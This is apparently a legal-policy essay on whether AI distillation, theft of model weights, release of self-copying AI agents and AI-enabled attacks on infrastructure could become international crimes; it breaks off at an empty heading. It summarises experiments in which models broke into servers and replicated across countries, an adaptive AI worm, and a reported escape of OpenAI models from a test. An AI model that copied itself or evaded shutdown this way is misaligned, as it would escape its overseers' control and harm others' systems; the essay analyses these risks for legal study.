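Most of the public argument about stolen AI in 2026 concerned distillation. In February Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, as AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports.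 In the same memorandum, he warned that distillers can strip security protocols from the models they produce, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

In the memorandum, the government promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. A day later the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

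The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by 43 votes to 0. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The person querying the model must have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that specifically forbid training another model this way. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the queries.

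Despite its title, the bill would not make model theft a crime. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies. The president could also choose to freeze their American assets. The bill's definition of an attack refers to querying a model, so it does not seem to cover someone who breaks in and copies the weights. The bill protects only American-owned models, and its penalties apply only to foreigners.

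The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Just Security had noted in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In October, members of both parties proposed a separate bill under which a federal standards institute would write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

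On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made more detailed accusations in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, and that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

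The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations.

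Sokhansanj argued in July that distillation, as the companies describe it, is not theft. He says that it does not copy a model's code, which copyright may protect, and that copyright does not protect answers an AI system writes without enough human authorship. He also says that asking questions does not use a patented method, and that trade-secret law requires the owner to keep the information secret, while anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers.

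Sokhansanj thinks the best reply to his conclusion is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than any ordinary customer could. A federal appeals court accepted a similar idea in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* when it let a trade-secret claim over mass copying of online insurance quotes go ahead, but that case involved a private database and allegedly copied code. Sokhansanj accepts that his conclusion would change if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but he sees no evidence that they have. In its memorandum, the White House alleges that distillers used jailbreaking, meaning prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, "to expose proprietary information". The trade-secret claim would be stronger if they obtained more than the hidden instructions that guide a model's answers.

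Distillers may still commit a crime in how they gain access. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the hacking convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public website to obtain protected records. By the same reasoning, a company that returns under false names after a provider has blocked it might be liable. Breaking the terms of service alone generally isn't enough.

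He also doubts that distillation contributes much to Chinese progress. Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. The September advisory weakens this point because it accuses DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. But the accusations come from the American government and the companies whose models were allegedly distilled, and China disputes them.

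His legal argument is harder to answer. At a trial in 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil each other's models. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. It would be hard to persuade other states that a common industry practice becomes an international crime when a foreign company does it in breach of an American company's terms of service.

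### The five tests

Distillation fails the test of a shared definition, so copying weights is the only plausible candidate left. The analysis below applies the tests by inference from existing law.

States already agree that breaking into a computer is a crime, but a treaty on weights would also have to cover theft by insiders and specify which models it protects. Frontier models do not stay at the frontier for long, so a fixed threshold of computing power or ability would soon include ordinary products. The parties would therefore probably need a list they could revise.

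Some state nearly always has ordinary jurisdiction over a theft of model weights. The state where the server stood can claim jurisdiction based on territory, and the thief's own state can claim it based on nationality, even if the owner's state has no claim, as in the Norwegian example. A more serious problem arises when a state with jurisdiction has no criminal law on trade secrets, just as the Philippines had no law on computer crime when the Love Bug spread. That state can fix the problem by passing an ordinary statute.

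Whether a government will defend the thief depends on who he is. An employee who acts for his own profit may get no support from any state. A group skilled enough to break into a leading AI company is more likely to have a government's backing, or at least to have stolen something a government wants. China objected strongly to an advisory that alleged only that officials knew about distillation, and it would probably object more to a foreign trial of its own engineers.

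Weight theft most clearly fails the test of acceptance, since no treaty or established practice gives states with no link to the theft a right to try it. Even the United States has so far relied on ordinary prosecutions, sanctions and diplomatic warnings. The case for wider jurisdiction depends mostly on the remaining test, which is whether the theft harms states in common.

### Dangerous material or a lost advantage

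The best argument that stolen weights threaten all states is an analogy with nuclear material. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material makes it an offence to steal or embezzle such material, and its parties must prosecute or extradite suspects wherever the theft took place. The offence doesn't require anyone to have built a weapon or injured someone, because material taken in one country could later kill people in another. Embezzlement also covers insiders whom the cybercrime treaties may miss.

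A capable model could present a similar danger. A thief might copy it in California, remove its safeguards in a second country and use it to attack hospitals in a third. The third country could try the attackers afterwards, but it would have had no jurisdiction over the theft before the attack, when the model might still have been contained. With universal jurisdiction, it could arrest a courier or broker passing through, which might stop the weights from spreading further.

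Most of the known harm, however, falls on a few companies and one or two governments. H.R. 8283 describes extraction as a threat to American security, foreign policy and competitiveness. A state can already defend such interests through its territorial jurisdiction and perhaps the protective principle. Other countries may even gain from copied abilities, whereas merchants got no comparable benefit from piracy. Chan reports that some users see Chinese models such as Kimi K3 as more efficient and affordable alternatives to American ones.

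Companies also lawfully publish the weights of models that are only somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. If anyone may soon be able to download a similarly capable model, stealing one mainly makes the danger arrive sooner. By contrast, governments tightly control who may hold weapons-grade nuclear material, so a thief who steals it gets something he could not soon obtain lawfully.

This objection is weaker if the thief takes a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release, because open models probably lag further behind it than behind models on public sale. The lag may also depend partly on distillation. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly using Fable to build the open-weight Kimi K3. If distillation became harder, open models might fall further behind,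 which would make stolen weights more valuable.

The nuclear comparison therefore supports, at most, an offence limited to models that have dangerous abilities and that nobody can lawfully download. Even then, it supports only a duty among treaty parties to prosecute or extradite, which is what the 1980 convention created.

### Counterfeiting as a model

Counterfeiting is a better precedent than piracy for most thefts of weights. Pirates operate on the high seas, whereas a weight thief acts on some state's territory, and a government may well defend him. Forged currency raised the same problems of foreign victims and uninterested local police, and the 1929 counterfeiting convention addressed them without giving every state jurisdiction.

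A similar treaty could require each party to punish the theft of a foreign company's weights as severely as the theft of a domestic company's. It would cover insiders and require the criminal penalties that TRIPS leaves optional. Central offices could exchange technical descriptions of stolen models, as their predecessors exchanged specimen banknotes, and help one another recognise altered copies. Police could preserve evidence before a suspect deleted it. These measures would do little once a hostile government had the weights, because a model can run unseen on private servers, whereas forged notes have to be passed to other people.

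Reciprocity would also be weaker than it was in 1929, because nearly every government then had a currency to protect, while few countries now have a frontier AI company. China, like the United States, has AI companies worth stealing from, but several of the leading Chinese ones publish their weights, so a promise to punish theft would currently protect American companies more.

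## Releasing AI agents that copy themselves

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, whereas a self-replicating agent can copy itself to other machines and keep running there without human help. Ordinary computer worms have spread this way for decades, but each carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so it stops spreading once owners repair the flaws it exploits. An AI agent can look for a different flaw on every machine it reaches.

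### What the experiments have shown

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto another machine and gave each system ten attempts. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that 11 succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in seven attempts, and a model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in three. The tests ran in containers, sealed compartments on one server that behave like separate computers. The researchers supplied login details for the target, so the systems had to set up a working copy but did not have to break in.

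*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which models also had to break in, by finding a flaw in a web server and stealing its passwords, before installing a working copy of themselves there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. In a single further run, started on a machine in Canada, it copied itself to the United States, and the copies spread to Finland and India, within 2 hours 41 minutes and without human help. The targets were easy, with one common flaw each and no other defences, and the researchers had arranged the machines so that each copy knew where to find the next target.

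*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the worm that became public in June 2026, which had to find its own way through a larger network. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with known security flaws. On average, it copied itself to 62% of the machines. Those with a suitable graphics chip ran the worm's AI model, and weaker devices sent requests to them. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended.

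However, every machine on that network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They say that dividing a network into even a few separate parts would greatly limit the worm. The worm took about five days to reach half the machines, and the researchers had chosen not to give it the ability to hide.

Anthropic's October 2026 report examined whether a self-copying AI agent could run on cheap household devices instead of powerful servers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that a small model could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. The team also split a larger model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. The split model produced less than one word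 every two seconds.

In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a bigger open-weight model, spread to all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that each device had an open connection that required no login, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

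Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He has a point about the eight-device test, since a copy that depends on a model elsewhere cannot keep running without it. His objection does not apply to the chain from Canada to India, in which each copy broke into the next machine and ran its own model there.

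None of these experiments tested whether an agent could survive for months while owners and internet companies tried to remove it. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The 2026 experiments have made the finding about copying out of date, but not the finding about keeping access.

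Stanciuc reports that a replicator on household devices would probably need a day or more for each copy. It would also send large files between devices that rarely communicate, which internet providers could notice. Even a network of two million devices would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. But a replicator has no central point that anyone can switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises people to make systems harder for replicators to infect, but also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

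### Where present law stops

Releasing an agent in order to break into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries. Both cybercrime treaties cover the break-in as illegal access and, if the agent damages files or cripples a machine, as interference with data or systems too. The person who releases the agent can be guilty without having wanted the damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm that he expected to be harmless, but it spread far faster than he planned and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access.

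The law is less certain about devices with no protection. An agent that installs itself on a television box with no password might not break the law in a country like Azerbaijan, which protects only secured systems. Azerbaijan also punishes interference with data only if it causes serious harm, and slowing a box down a little does hardly any. Anthropic's eight-device test used this kind of unprotected connection.

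An agent that rents its own servers may break no law. Suppose someone gives an agent an open-weight model, some money and an instruction to keep itself running. It rents a server, copies itself there, sells its work and uses the earnings to rent another. The server companies have agreed to the rental, and anyone may download the model. If the agent pays its bills and gives no false identity, it is hard to find an offence in either treaty.

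Some people already want to build services for such agents. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* describes Moltbunker, a project that promises to let agents copy themselves across a network with no central gatekeeper. The post calls Moltbunker a likely cryptocurrency scam, but says a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

### A draft offence

A new offence would therefore matter most for unprotected devices and rented servers. No treaty contains one, so the wording below is only an illustration, based on the experiments and on the cybercrime treaties:

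> A person commits an offence by starting an AI agent while knowing that its copies are likely to spread to computers the person has no right to use, or beyond the person's power to stop them. The agent must be able to set up working copies of itself on other computers, and those copies must be able to do the same without human help.

"Starting" an agent means setting it running. This is narrower than "deploying" or "releasing" one, which could include publishing a model's weights for others to download. "Set up" is deliberately wider than "transfer", because in some of the runs by Air and colleagues the agent had the new machine download the weights from a public website instead of sending them itself.

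Self-replication is harder to define. Pan and colleagues require a running copy that has the same functions as the original and does not depend on it. This sensibly excludes backups and stored files. It also excludes an agent that installs a different model, since that agent has not copied itself. In tests by Air and colleagues, the most successful attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had no access to its own weights, so in 29 of 36 runs it broke in and installed a Qwen model instead. A legislator worried about uncontrolled AI might want to cover that too.

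The copies of Guan's worm on cameras and similar devices relied on models running on other infected machines. Individually, those copies fail the requirement of independence, but the network as a whole could survive the loss of any single machine. A better test would be whether the copies together can carry on without the person who started them. Under that test, an agent that copies only its instructions and memory, and relies on one company's model for its reasoning, would usually fall outside the offence, because the company can cut off every copy.

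Lawyers would also argue in court over the word "can". In the tests by Air and colleagues, one larger Qwen model completed the first copy in 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. Prosecutors would need experts to explain how often an agent must succeed to count legally as able to replicate, and the dispute over Anthropic's report suggests experts would disagree.

The remaining choice is how much the person must have known. The draft requires knowledge. A broader version could accept recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. The broadest would punish any release, including publishing the weights, whatever the person knew. The table compares the results in four cases.

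| Case | Any release | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratory experiment | Researchers guilty if a copy gets out | Guilty only if they ignored a serious risk of escape | Not guilty |
| Software that copies itself across its owner's servers | Owner guilty if a copy strays | Guilty only if the owner ignored that risk | Not guilty |
| Open-weight model that a stranger turns into a replicator | Developer and stranger both guilty | Stranger guilty | Stranger guilty if he knew it would spread |
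| Deliberate release onto the internet | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

A sealed experiment like Guan's is lawful under the draft because the researchers have a right to use every machine and can stop every copy. The chain from Canada to India is closer to being a crime. The researchers controlled all four machines, but these had public internet addresses, and an agent that attacked the wrong address would have reached a stranger's computer. If recklessness were enough, a prosecutor could ask how likely that was and what the researchers had done to prevent it.

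Companies routinely use software that starts extra copies of a program when demand rises, and the draft would not criminalize this, for the same reasons. It would criminalize giving an agent its own money and accounts while keeping no means of shutting it down. Someone who does this may have every right to rent the servers, but has knowingly let the copies spread beyond anyone's control. Present law seems not to cover this conduct.

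Punishing any release of an open-weight model would criminalize many ordinary developers. The models that replicated in these experiments were general-purpose and anyone could download them, so their developers could not choose who used them. A person who publishes a ready-made replicator is harder to excuse. Air and colleagues published their prompts and setup scripts, whereas Guan and colleagues withheld their code and plan to share it only with vetted researchers. The draft covers neither kind of release, because it requires a person to start a replicator. A separate clause could cover people who supply such tools intending others to release a replicator, as the treaties already do for hacking tools.

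Deliberate release is an offence under all three versions. Under the draft, the crime is complete when the agent starts running, so police could act before it makes any copies.

Knowledge seems the best standard for an international offence. The cybercrime treaties already require intent, and countries define recklessness in different ways. A country could still punish reckless release under its own law.

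### The ship without nationality

Besides piracy, the law of the sea has another category, the stateless vessel, that might suit an agent with no known operator. Under article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship on the high seas may board a foreign vessel if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality, even if it does not suspect a crime. A stateless vessel has no flag state whose rights the boarding could infringe, and no flag state is answerable for what the vessel does.

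A self-copying agent is in a similar position if no one knows who released it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified person or company, and warn of economic instability if unregistered agents learn to copy themselves.

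The comparison with ships is an inference from that proposal. If states required registration, they could treat an unregistered agent much as navies treat a ship without a flag, and inspect or stop it for that reason alone. They would not have to prove that it could replicate, which avoids the hardest part of the definition. But registration would be harder to enforce than at sea, because a ship is large and eventually needs a port, while an agent can copy itself in about an hour.

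Even at sea, this rule covers stopping the vessel rather than trying the people on it. But in *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982), an American appeals court held that any state may apply its criminal law to a stateless ship. Some lawyers think the boarding state still needs a link to the crew or the crime. Crew members normally have a nationality even when their ship does not, and so does a person who releases an agent. The analogy therefore supports shutting down the agent more strongly than it supports trying the person who released it.

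The comparison with stateless vessels fails completely on location, as the comparison with piracy did. Article 110 does not allow a foreign warship to board a stateless vessel in another country's harbour, and every copy of an agent is likewise on a machine inside some state's territory. That state can already order the copy's removal without any special rule, and treating the copy as a stateless vessel would give other states no power to enter.

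### Disabling copies in other countries

Air and colleagues note that stopping a replicator means disabling every copy. If their chain had been a real attack, Canadian police could have dealt with the first machine but would have needed help from the United States, Finland and India for the rest. The emergency contact points under the UN cybercrime treaty are there to preserve data, but stopping a replicator may require deleting data.

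Police have removed malware from foreign computers. In 2019 the French gendarmerie took over a server that controlled a worm called Retadup and used the server to make infected machines delete the worm. This cleaned about 850,000 computers, most of them outside France. The police did not have to break into the machines, because the machines had contacted the French server. When the French security company Sekoia later gained control of an address used by another worm, PlugX, it let each country's authorities decide whether to clean the machines on their territory. Neither method would work against a replicator that runs its own model and never contacts a central server.

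Without such a server, police would have to enter each machine, which would again raise the problem of sovereignty when the machine was abroad. An agent that spread by itself and repaired what it found would not solve this problem, because a government that sent one across foreign networks would be intruding on other people's machines, as the original replicator did. David Lie, a computer security professor quoted by Mogensen (2026) in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, says that AI can fix weaknesses as well as attack them, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair flaws. A company could use such a tool on its own network.

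International law excuses some breaches on grounds of necessity. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A breach to stop a self-copying agent that was shutting down hospitals might meet this standard if the host country refused to act. If an agent needed a day to make each copy, there would usually be time to ask the host country to act.

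Getting states' consent in advance is more promising. A treaty on self-copying agents could follow the nineteenth-century agreements on searching slave ships and let one party disable copies in another's territory, provided it gave immediate notice, kept a copy as evidence and paid for any damage. States that objected to this could instead promise to remove copies from their own networks within a fixed time. Internet providers could do much of that work by isolating infected devices.

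American legislators have concentrated on developers. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and entered another company's systems, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, preserve records, including the weights, for investigators, and obey emergency orders. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

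The bill would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It would be most useful while a model still ran on its developer's servers, because the developer could not shut down a copy on somebody else's machine. The small open-weight models in these experiments would also probably fall below the thresholds.

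### Applying the five tests

Of the three kinds of conduct, releasing a replicator can most plausibly be said to harm all states. The releaser cannot easily confine it to one country, and it may infect machines in their own. Earlier worms caused international harm without AI. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017 and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Other countries may benefit when a rival copies an American model, but it is hard to see what any government gains from an agent that nobody controls. However, the harm from AI replicators is still a prediction, and a replicator that quietly rented servers and paid for them might injure nobody for a long time.

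The case for universal jurisdiction is weakest on shared definition and acceptance by states. Pan and colleagues note that several international statements on AI safety treat self-replication as a line developers must not cross. But some leading companies have given it less weight in their own rules. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release, and Anthropic dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards. Governments would have to agree on what replication is and whether it is dangerous enough to punish even when it has caused no other harm.

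Ordinary jurisdiction covers most cases, because the country where someone starts the agent and every country where a copy does damage can claim territorial jurisdiction. The more likely obstacles are that the country where the agent was started has no suitable offence, as in the rented-server case, or that nobody can identify the person who released it. A treaty requiring each party to adopt the offence would fix the first problem. Letting more countries hold a trial would not help identify the releaser.

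Few governments would want to defend a hobbyist or criminal who released a self-copying agent, particularly if it had spread through their own networks. In this respect, such a person is more like a pirate than most hackers are, because a government would gain little from sheltering someone who can't control the agent he released. A government that had ordered the release would have more reason to defend him.

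States have shown almost no acceptance of this as a crime under universal jurisdiction. No treaty makes releasing a self-replicating agent a crime in itself, and there appear to be no trials or official claims from which a customary rule could develop. Existing offences cover the most harmful releases, so prosecutors have had little reason to ask for a new one. Governments agreed on the hijacking convention quickly, but they faced real hijackings and could easily describe the crime.

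## AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure

Any state may already try some of the people who attack infrastructure by computer. War crimes and crimes against humanity fall under universal jurisdiction, and they are defined by what a person did and the harm that followed, regardless of the tool. Someone who uses an AI agent to shut down a hospital during a war can therefore face the same charge as someone who shells it. The law has gaps in peacetime, when treaties cover only some targets and weapons.

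### Attacks in war

On 3 December 2025 the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a policy on crimes committed or assisted by computer. ASIL calls it the first major response by an international prosecuting authority to how new technology affects its work. The policy creates no new offences. According to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*, ordinary hacking stays outside the court's jurisdiction unless it is part of, or helps someone commit, one of the court's existing crimes. A month later, the Chatham House study *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) extended the analysis to national courts, where such cases would ordinarily have to be brought.

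To convict someone of a war crime over an attack on a power station, a prosecutor must show a connection with an armed conflict, either between states or within one. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), since followed by a final version, explains that the conflict must have played a substantial part in the crime, for example by giving the attacker the opportunity or the motive. A gang that extorts money from a hospital while the country happens to be at war has probably not committed a war crime.

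The laws of war must also protect the target. They protect civilians, hospitals and civilian property, but a power grid is a difficult case because an air base and a maternity ward may draw electricity from the same substation. If the substation contributes effectively to military action and disabling it offers a definite military advantage, it is a lawful target. Even then, in a war between states, anyone who launches an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage commits a crime.

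Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the prosecutor's office may go further and treat an attack on a system shared by civilians and the military as an attack on civilians, at least if the attacker could have isolated the military part and deliberately did not. This could matter more for hackers than for bombers, because an intruder in a grid's control system can sometimes choose which circuits to switch off.

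The operation must then amount to an "attack", which the laws of war define as an act of violence. Governments increasingly accept that a computer operation qualifies if it causes death, injury or physical damage, even indirectly. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a computer attack on the grid cut off their hospital's electricity. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor notes that the crime of directing an attack against civilians is complete at launch, even if the attack harms no one.

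States disagree about whether stopping something from working, without physically damaging it, counts as an "attack". Denmark, Israel and Peru limit the term to physical damage, while the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that disabling a computer network is enough. There is a similar dispute over whether data is an "object" that someone can attack, for example by deleting the list of people entitled to a state pension. The prosecutor's office has not taken a side on data. Under the narrower reading of "attack", a blackout that only inconveniences people would not be a war crime, but one that foreseeably kills hospital patients could be.

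Finally, the attacker must generally have acted with intent and knowledge. Wilmshurst and colleagues contrast Stuxnet with NotPetya. Stuxnet was designed to affect industrial control systems, so its makers could hardly claim that the damage to Iran's nuclear programme was accidental. NotPetya seems to have been meant for Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, but it spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries. Under the draft policy, deliberately using a destructive worm that spreads indiscriminately may itself amount to an intentional attack on civilians. A person who released a destructive self-copying agent in wartime could face that charge. Intent is harder to prove if the agent chose a target that its operator did not foresee.

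Water systems have additional protection. It is a war crime to starve civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of things they need to survive, including drinking-water installations. The prosecutor must prove intent to starve civilians, but does not have to prove that anyone starved.

### Campaigns against civilians

Crimes against humanity can be committed in peacetime. The prosecutor must show that the accused committed a listed act, such as murder, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and knew of the attack. The ICC's statute also requires the attack to follow the policy of a state or organisation.

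The draft policy lists hacking a power grid, water supply or hospital as a possible means of murder if people die and the hacker meant to kill or knew that deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. An attack can count even if it kills only a few people, as long as it is part of a larger campaign. The organisation behind the campaign can be a rebel group or, in principle, a group of hackers. A gang that repeatedly disabled hospitals to kill patients might qualify even in peacetime, but a single extortion attempt that went wrong would not.

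No court appears to have applied either crime to a computer attack on infrastructure. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* cites national precedents from Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany, but these are convictions and prosecutions of fighters who posed for photographs or videos with mutilated bodies. The ICC is reportedly investigating computer attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure, but Digital Watch found no publicly known ICC case focused on computer-enabled crimes. More than 100 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace, individually or through regional statements, but only Austria has mentioned international criminal law.

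The lack of explicit rules on AI matters less for jurisdiction than it would for a new offence, because states have already accepted universal jurisdiction over the underlying crimes. In a first case, the defence would more likely contest whether the operation was an "attack" or whether the accused intended the harm.

### What the peacetime treaties cover

Outside war and organised campaigns against civilians, foreign courts depend mainly on treaties that require parties to prosecute or extradite people who attack particular kinds of infrastructure. Most of these treaties were written with bombs and guns in mind, so how they apply to hacking must largely be inferred from their wording.

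Aviation has the best coverage. The 1971 Montreal convention makes it an offence to damage air navigation facilities or interfere with their operation if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight. A hacker who blanks an air traffic controller's radar screen could commit this offence, as long as the facility serves international flights. The convention also makes it an offence to endanger a flight by knowingly sending false information, which could cover a hacker who sends a pilot a false instruction.

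However, the convention's requirement that each party give its courts jurisdiction over suspects who are merely present on its territory covers only offences such as destroying an aircraft or planting a device on one. It does not cover interfering with navigation facilities or sending false messages. A state could therefore have a duty to send the hacker's case to its prosecutors without having given its courts the power to try it.

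The 2010 Beijing convention removes this weakness and covers hacking more clearly. Its definition of air navigation facilities includes "signals, data, information or systems necessary for the navigation of the aircraft". A protocol adopted alongside it extends the hijacking convention to people who seize an aircraft "by any technological means" and drops the requirement that they be on board. Both agreements are in force, but far fewer states have joined them than the older treaties.

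The 1988 shipping convention, which an American court used in the case of the cook Lei Shi, covers serious interference with maritime navigational facilities if it is likely to endanger a ship. It also covers false information that endangers a ship, so feeding a ship a false position could be an offence. Taking over a ship's steering computer fits less well, because the clause on seizing control requires force, a threat or "any other form of intimidation", and a hacker can act without the crew noticing. The convention mostly does not cover attacks on ports, such as the 2017 NotPetya attack that paralysed container terminals belonging to the shipping company Maersk, because a stopped crane does not normally endanger navigation.

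The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings has the most suitable list of targets. It covers public and private facilities that supply the public with water, energy, fuel or communications, as well as government buildings and public transport. But the offender must use an "explosive or other lethal device", which the convention defines as a weapon or device that works by explosion, fire, toxic substances or radiation. Malicious code does not fit this definition. A prosecutor might argue that a hacker who made a chemical plant release chlorine had turned the plant into such a device, but courts usually read criminal definitions narrowly. The argument would not work for a hacker who only switched off the electricity.

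The main treaty for nuclear power stations, the 1980 convention on nuclear material as amended in 2005, covers "interfering with the operation of a nuclear facility" if the offender intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage from radiation, or knows that this is likely. Disabling a reactor's cooling system by computer could meet this definition. A separate 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism covers anyone who uses or damages a nuclear facility in a way that releases or risks releasing radioactive material, with intent to cause serious harm or coerce a government. Neither treaty covers a hacker who makes a reactor shut down safely and leaves a region without power, because the shutdown creates no danger from radiation.

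The main gap is therefore a peacetime attack on a national grid, a waterworks, a pipeline or an ordinary hospital. If someone blows up a substation to cause extensive destruction and major economic loss, the bombings convention can oblige any party that finds the suspect to prosecute or extradite, but it does not apply if the suspect caused the same blackout with code. The law on war crimes, by contrast, applies whatever tool the attacker uses. The cybercrime treaties make the hacking an offence, but their duty to prosecute applies mainly when a state refuses to extradite its own national.

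### One power cut, in war and in peace

Suppose a citizen of state A, working in state B, tells an AI agent to cut off electricity to a city in state D in midwinter. The agent uses a server in state C to break into the grid operator's network, open the circuit breakers and delete the software that engineers need to close them. The power stays off for three days, and forty people die, including hospital patients and a citizen of state E. The attacker knew that deaths would follow. State F has no link to the attack or anyone involved.

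In the wartime version, A and D are fighting each other. The attacker is a volunteer who supports A and wants to frighten the city's civilians. No military base uses that part of the grid. In the peacetime version, he wants a ransom from the grid operator.

| Court | In war | In peace |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, as the attacker's home state | Yes, on the same basis |
| B | Yes, because he acted there | Yes, on the same basis |
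| C | Open to argument | Open to argument |
| D | Yes, because the power failed and people died there | Yes, on the same basis |
| E | Yes, as a victim's home state, if its law provides for this | Yes, on the same condition |
| F | Yes, under universal jurisdiction over war crimes | Not under customary law; perhaps under the optional clause of the UN cybercrime treaty |
| ICC | Yes, if A, B or D accepts its jurisdiction or the Security Council refers the case, and if the case is grave enough | No, unless the blackout was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians |

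States A to E have the same claims in both versions. The war gives F a right to hold a trial and may bring in the ICC. It may also require F to prosecute or extradite suspects. The Geneva Conventions impose that duty for "grave breaches". Where the 1977 protocol to the Conventions applies, these include deliberate attacks on civilians that cause death or serious injury.

In peacetime, F is in the same position as in the earlier hospital example, and could at most use the optional clause once the UN treaty is in force.

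Small changes to the facts could alter F's position. In the wartime version, if the substation also supplied an air base, F's prosecutors might have to prove that the civilian harm was clearly excessive or that the attacker could have spared the city. If the power came back within minutes and nobody was at risk, they would face the dispute over attacks that cause only a loss of function. In the peacetime version, F would gain universal jurisdiction if the attacker belonged to a group that was cutting power to city after city to kill people. A party to the Beijing convention would also have a duty to act if the attacker had deliberately disabled the city's air traffic control and endangered aircraft.

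None of these results depends on the AI agent. The table would be the same if the attacker had typed every command himself.

### Should the use of AI count against the attacker?

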